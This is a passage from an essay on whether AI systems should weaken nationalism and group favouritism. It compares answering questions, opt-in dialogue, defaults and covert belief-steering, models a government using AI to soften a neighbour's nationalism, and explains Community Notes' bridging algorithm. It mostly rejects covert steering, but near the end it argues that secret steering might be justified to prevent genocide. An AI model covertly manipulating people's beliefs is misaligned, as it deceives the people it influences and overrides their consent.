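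National loyalty can also protect people from domination. In October 1943, when the German occupiers tried to deport Denmark's Jews, other Danes hid them and helped more than 7,000 escape by boat to Sweden. Many of the rescuers regarded the Jews as fellow Danes. Independence movements in India, Ireland and Algeria also relied on national loyalty. People who felt equally attached to everyone might have been less willing to risk their lives to free one country.

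Harris worries that treatments for racism might weaken family ties too. Persson and Savulescu accept that the treatments would weaken some favouritism, but only the unjust kind, which they would welcome. This assumes that a treatment could weaken a minister's habit of giving jobs to his cousins without weakening a mother's love. If Marilynn Brewer is right that attachment to one's own group does not depend on hatred of outsiders, an AI could try to reduce only the hatred. It would have to check carefully that the attachment survived, and a survey measuring only people's warmth toward outsiders would not show whether it had.

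### Four forms of influence

These objections apply much more strongly to an AI that secretly steers people's beliefs than to one that answers their questions.

| Form of influence | Consent | Truthfulness | Openness | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | The person asked for it | She can check the answer elsewhere | She knows where the answer came from | High, since she can ask someone else |
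| Offering a dialogue that a person chose | She agreed to talk, though not to be convinced | Harder to check if the claims come quickly | Full, if the AI states its aim first | Usually high, since most effects fade |
| Setting a default for everyone | Most people never decide | The answers may be true but one-sided | Possible, if the developer publishes the setting | Low in practice, since few people change defaults |
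| Covertly steering beliefs | None | Misleading about its purpose, even if every statement is true | None | Low, since people cannot undo what they do not notice |

Defaults are the hardest to judge, because they are powerful and nobody can avoid them. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein pointed out that only 12% of Germans, who had to sign up, had agreed to donate their organs after death, compared with more than 99% of Austrians, who were donors unless they opted out. An AI similarly has to say something when a child asks whether her country is the best in the world, and whatever it usually says will influence millions of children. Its developer can at least publish the default and make it easy to change. It would also be reasonable to ask for wider public agreement before using a default to change loyalties than before using one to correct factual errors.

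Covert steering is dishonest and adds little persuasive power. Believers in conspiracy theories changed their minds about as much when the AI announced its aim in advance, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. Secrecy therefore mainly helps the persuader avoid public objections. It also follows that a label alone gives people little protection. The effects of a single conversation fade by themselves, but the constant exposure that could make people permanently less tribal would also make a mistake difficult to undo.

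### Softening a neighbour's nationalism

Suppose the government of A asks an AI to make people in B less nationalistic. The government says, perhaps sincerely, that it wants peace. As before, the territory is worth 100, war costs each side 15, and A has a 0.6 chance of winning, so the bargaining range is between 45 and 75.

If the campaign works, fewer people in B will volunteer to defend the territory, and A's chance of winning might rise to 0.8. A could then expect 0.8 × 100 − 15 = 65 from war, and B only 0.2 × 100 − 15 = 5. The settlements both sides would accept now give A between 65 and 95. Peace is no easier to reach, because this range is as wide as before, but A can demand 20 more. (Less hostility could also widen the range, if people in B had been willing to suffer just to hurt A.) A would gain from making B's people kinder, even if everything the AI told them was true.

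How the AI influences people matters a great deal. If someone in B asks whether A is planning an invasion, the AI should answer accurately, including any evidence that A is. It could also offer people in B a conversation about how the dispute looks from A's side, provided it told them that A's government was paying for it. Making every assistant in B play down B's claims by default would be much harder to defend, because neither B's citizens nor its government had agreed to it. Secretly steering people's views would violate accuracy, disclosure and consent, and if people in B discovered it, they would have a new and valid reason to distrust A.

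A good test is whether country A would let the same AI do the same thing to its own citizens. If both governments agreed to an open programme in both countries, neither would have to weaken its own position first. But if B were a dictatorship that lied to its people about A, its government would refuse. Its citizens might still want the truth, and an AI that answered their questions would be respecting their wishes more than the government did.

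The hardest case is a country on the edge of genocide, where secret steering might save many thousands of lives. The steering may be justified for the same reason as the God Machine's intervention against a murderer. But governments often exaggerate such dangers, so the AI would need very strong evidence that did not come only from A.

### Cooperation without merging

The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, thinks AI should help different groups work together without making them the same. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, Weyl argues that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in democracies, religions and corporations, because they can do things no individual can. He uses the word more loosely than usual, and this leads him to want to improve the connections between people instead of building a machine to replace their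 judgment.

Weyl emphasizes common knowledge, meaning things that people know and know that others know. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, everyone can see that the emperor is naked, but nobody can act on it until a child says so aloud. In its report on his December 2025 lecture, the Columbia Data Science Institute describes tools that create common knowledge across political divides. One is Polis, used in Taiwan, which groups people by their opinions and shows which statements win agreement from several groups. A related system, Community Notes, adds a note to a social media post only when people with different viewpoints find the note helpful.

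The method behind Community Notes, which X uses, is fairly simple. It treats each person's rating of a note roughly as

rating = *μ* + *i*(user) + *i*(note) + *f*(user) × *f*(note).

Here *μ* is the average rating and *i*(user) is how generous the rater usually is. The last term is the part of the rating that comes from the rater and the note having similar viewpoints. *i*(note) is the remaining support, which viewpoint does not explain, and X shows the note if *i*(note) is high enough.

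Suppose 80 users have a viewpoint of 1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. If 90% of the large camp and 10% of the small one like note P, it gets 74 likes. If 60% of each camp like note Q, it gets 60. P would win a simple vote. But if we leave out the first two terms, P has an *i*(note) of 0.5 and Q has 0.6, so this method ranks Q higher. A group cannot win just by being large, which would be useful in a dispute between a big country and a small one.

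These tools answer the objections to changing people's values reasonably well, because they are open, people choose to take part, and nobody has to give up a loyalty. But they favour whatever both sides already accept. In the American South in the 1950s, a statement that black and white children should go to school together would have divided people sharply by race and scored badly, though it was right. A system that promoted only statements with broad support could make it harder for a minority to change a majority's mind.

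Weyl would also like platforms to label posts with the communities that endorse or reject them. This might show people that the other side is less hostile than they thought. It might equally remind them of their own side whenever they read a post, and the minimal group experiments suggest that a reminder alone can produce favouritism. Nobody seems to have tested which effect would be larger.

In the dispute between A and B, an AI of this kind could invite people from both countries to propose and rate statements about the territory. If it found that most people on both sides wanted fishing boats to cross the border safely, it could publish the result so that each side knew what the other wanted. People in B would remain as attached to their country as before, and A would gain no advantage. The two governments would still have to agree on who owned the land.
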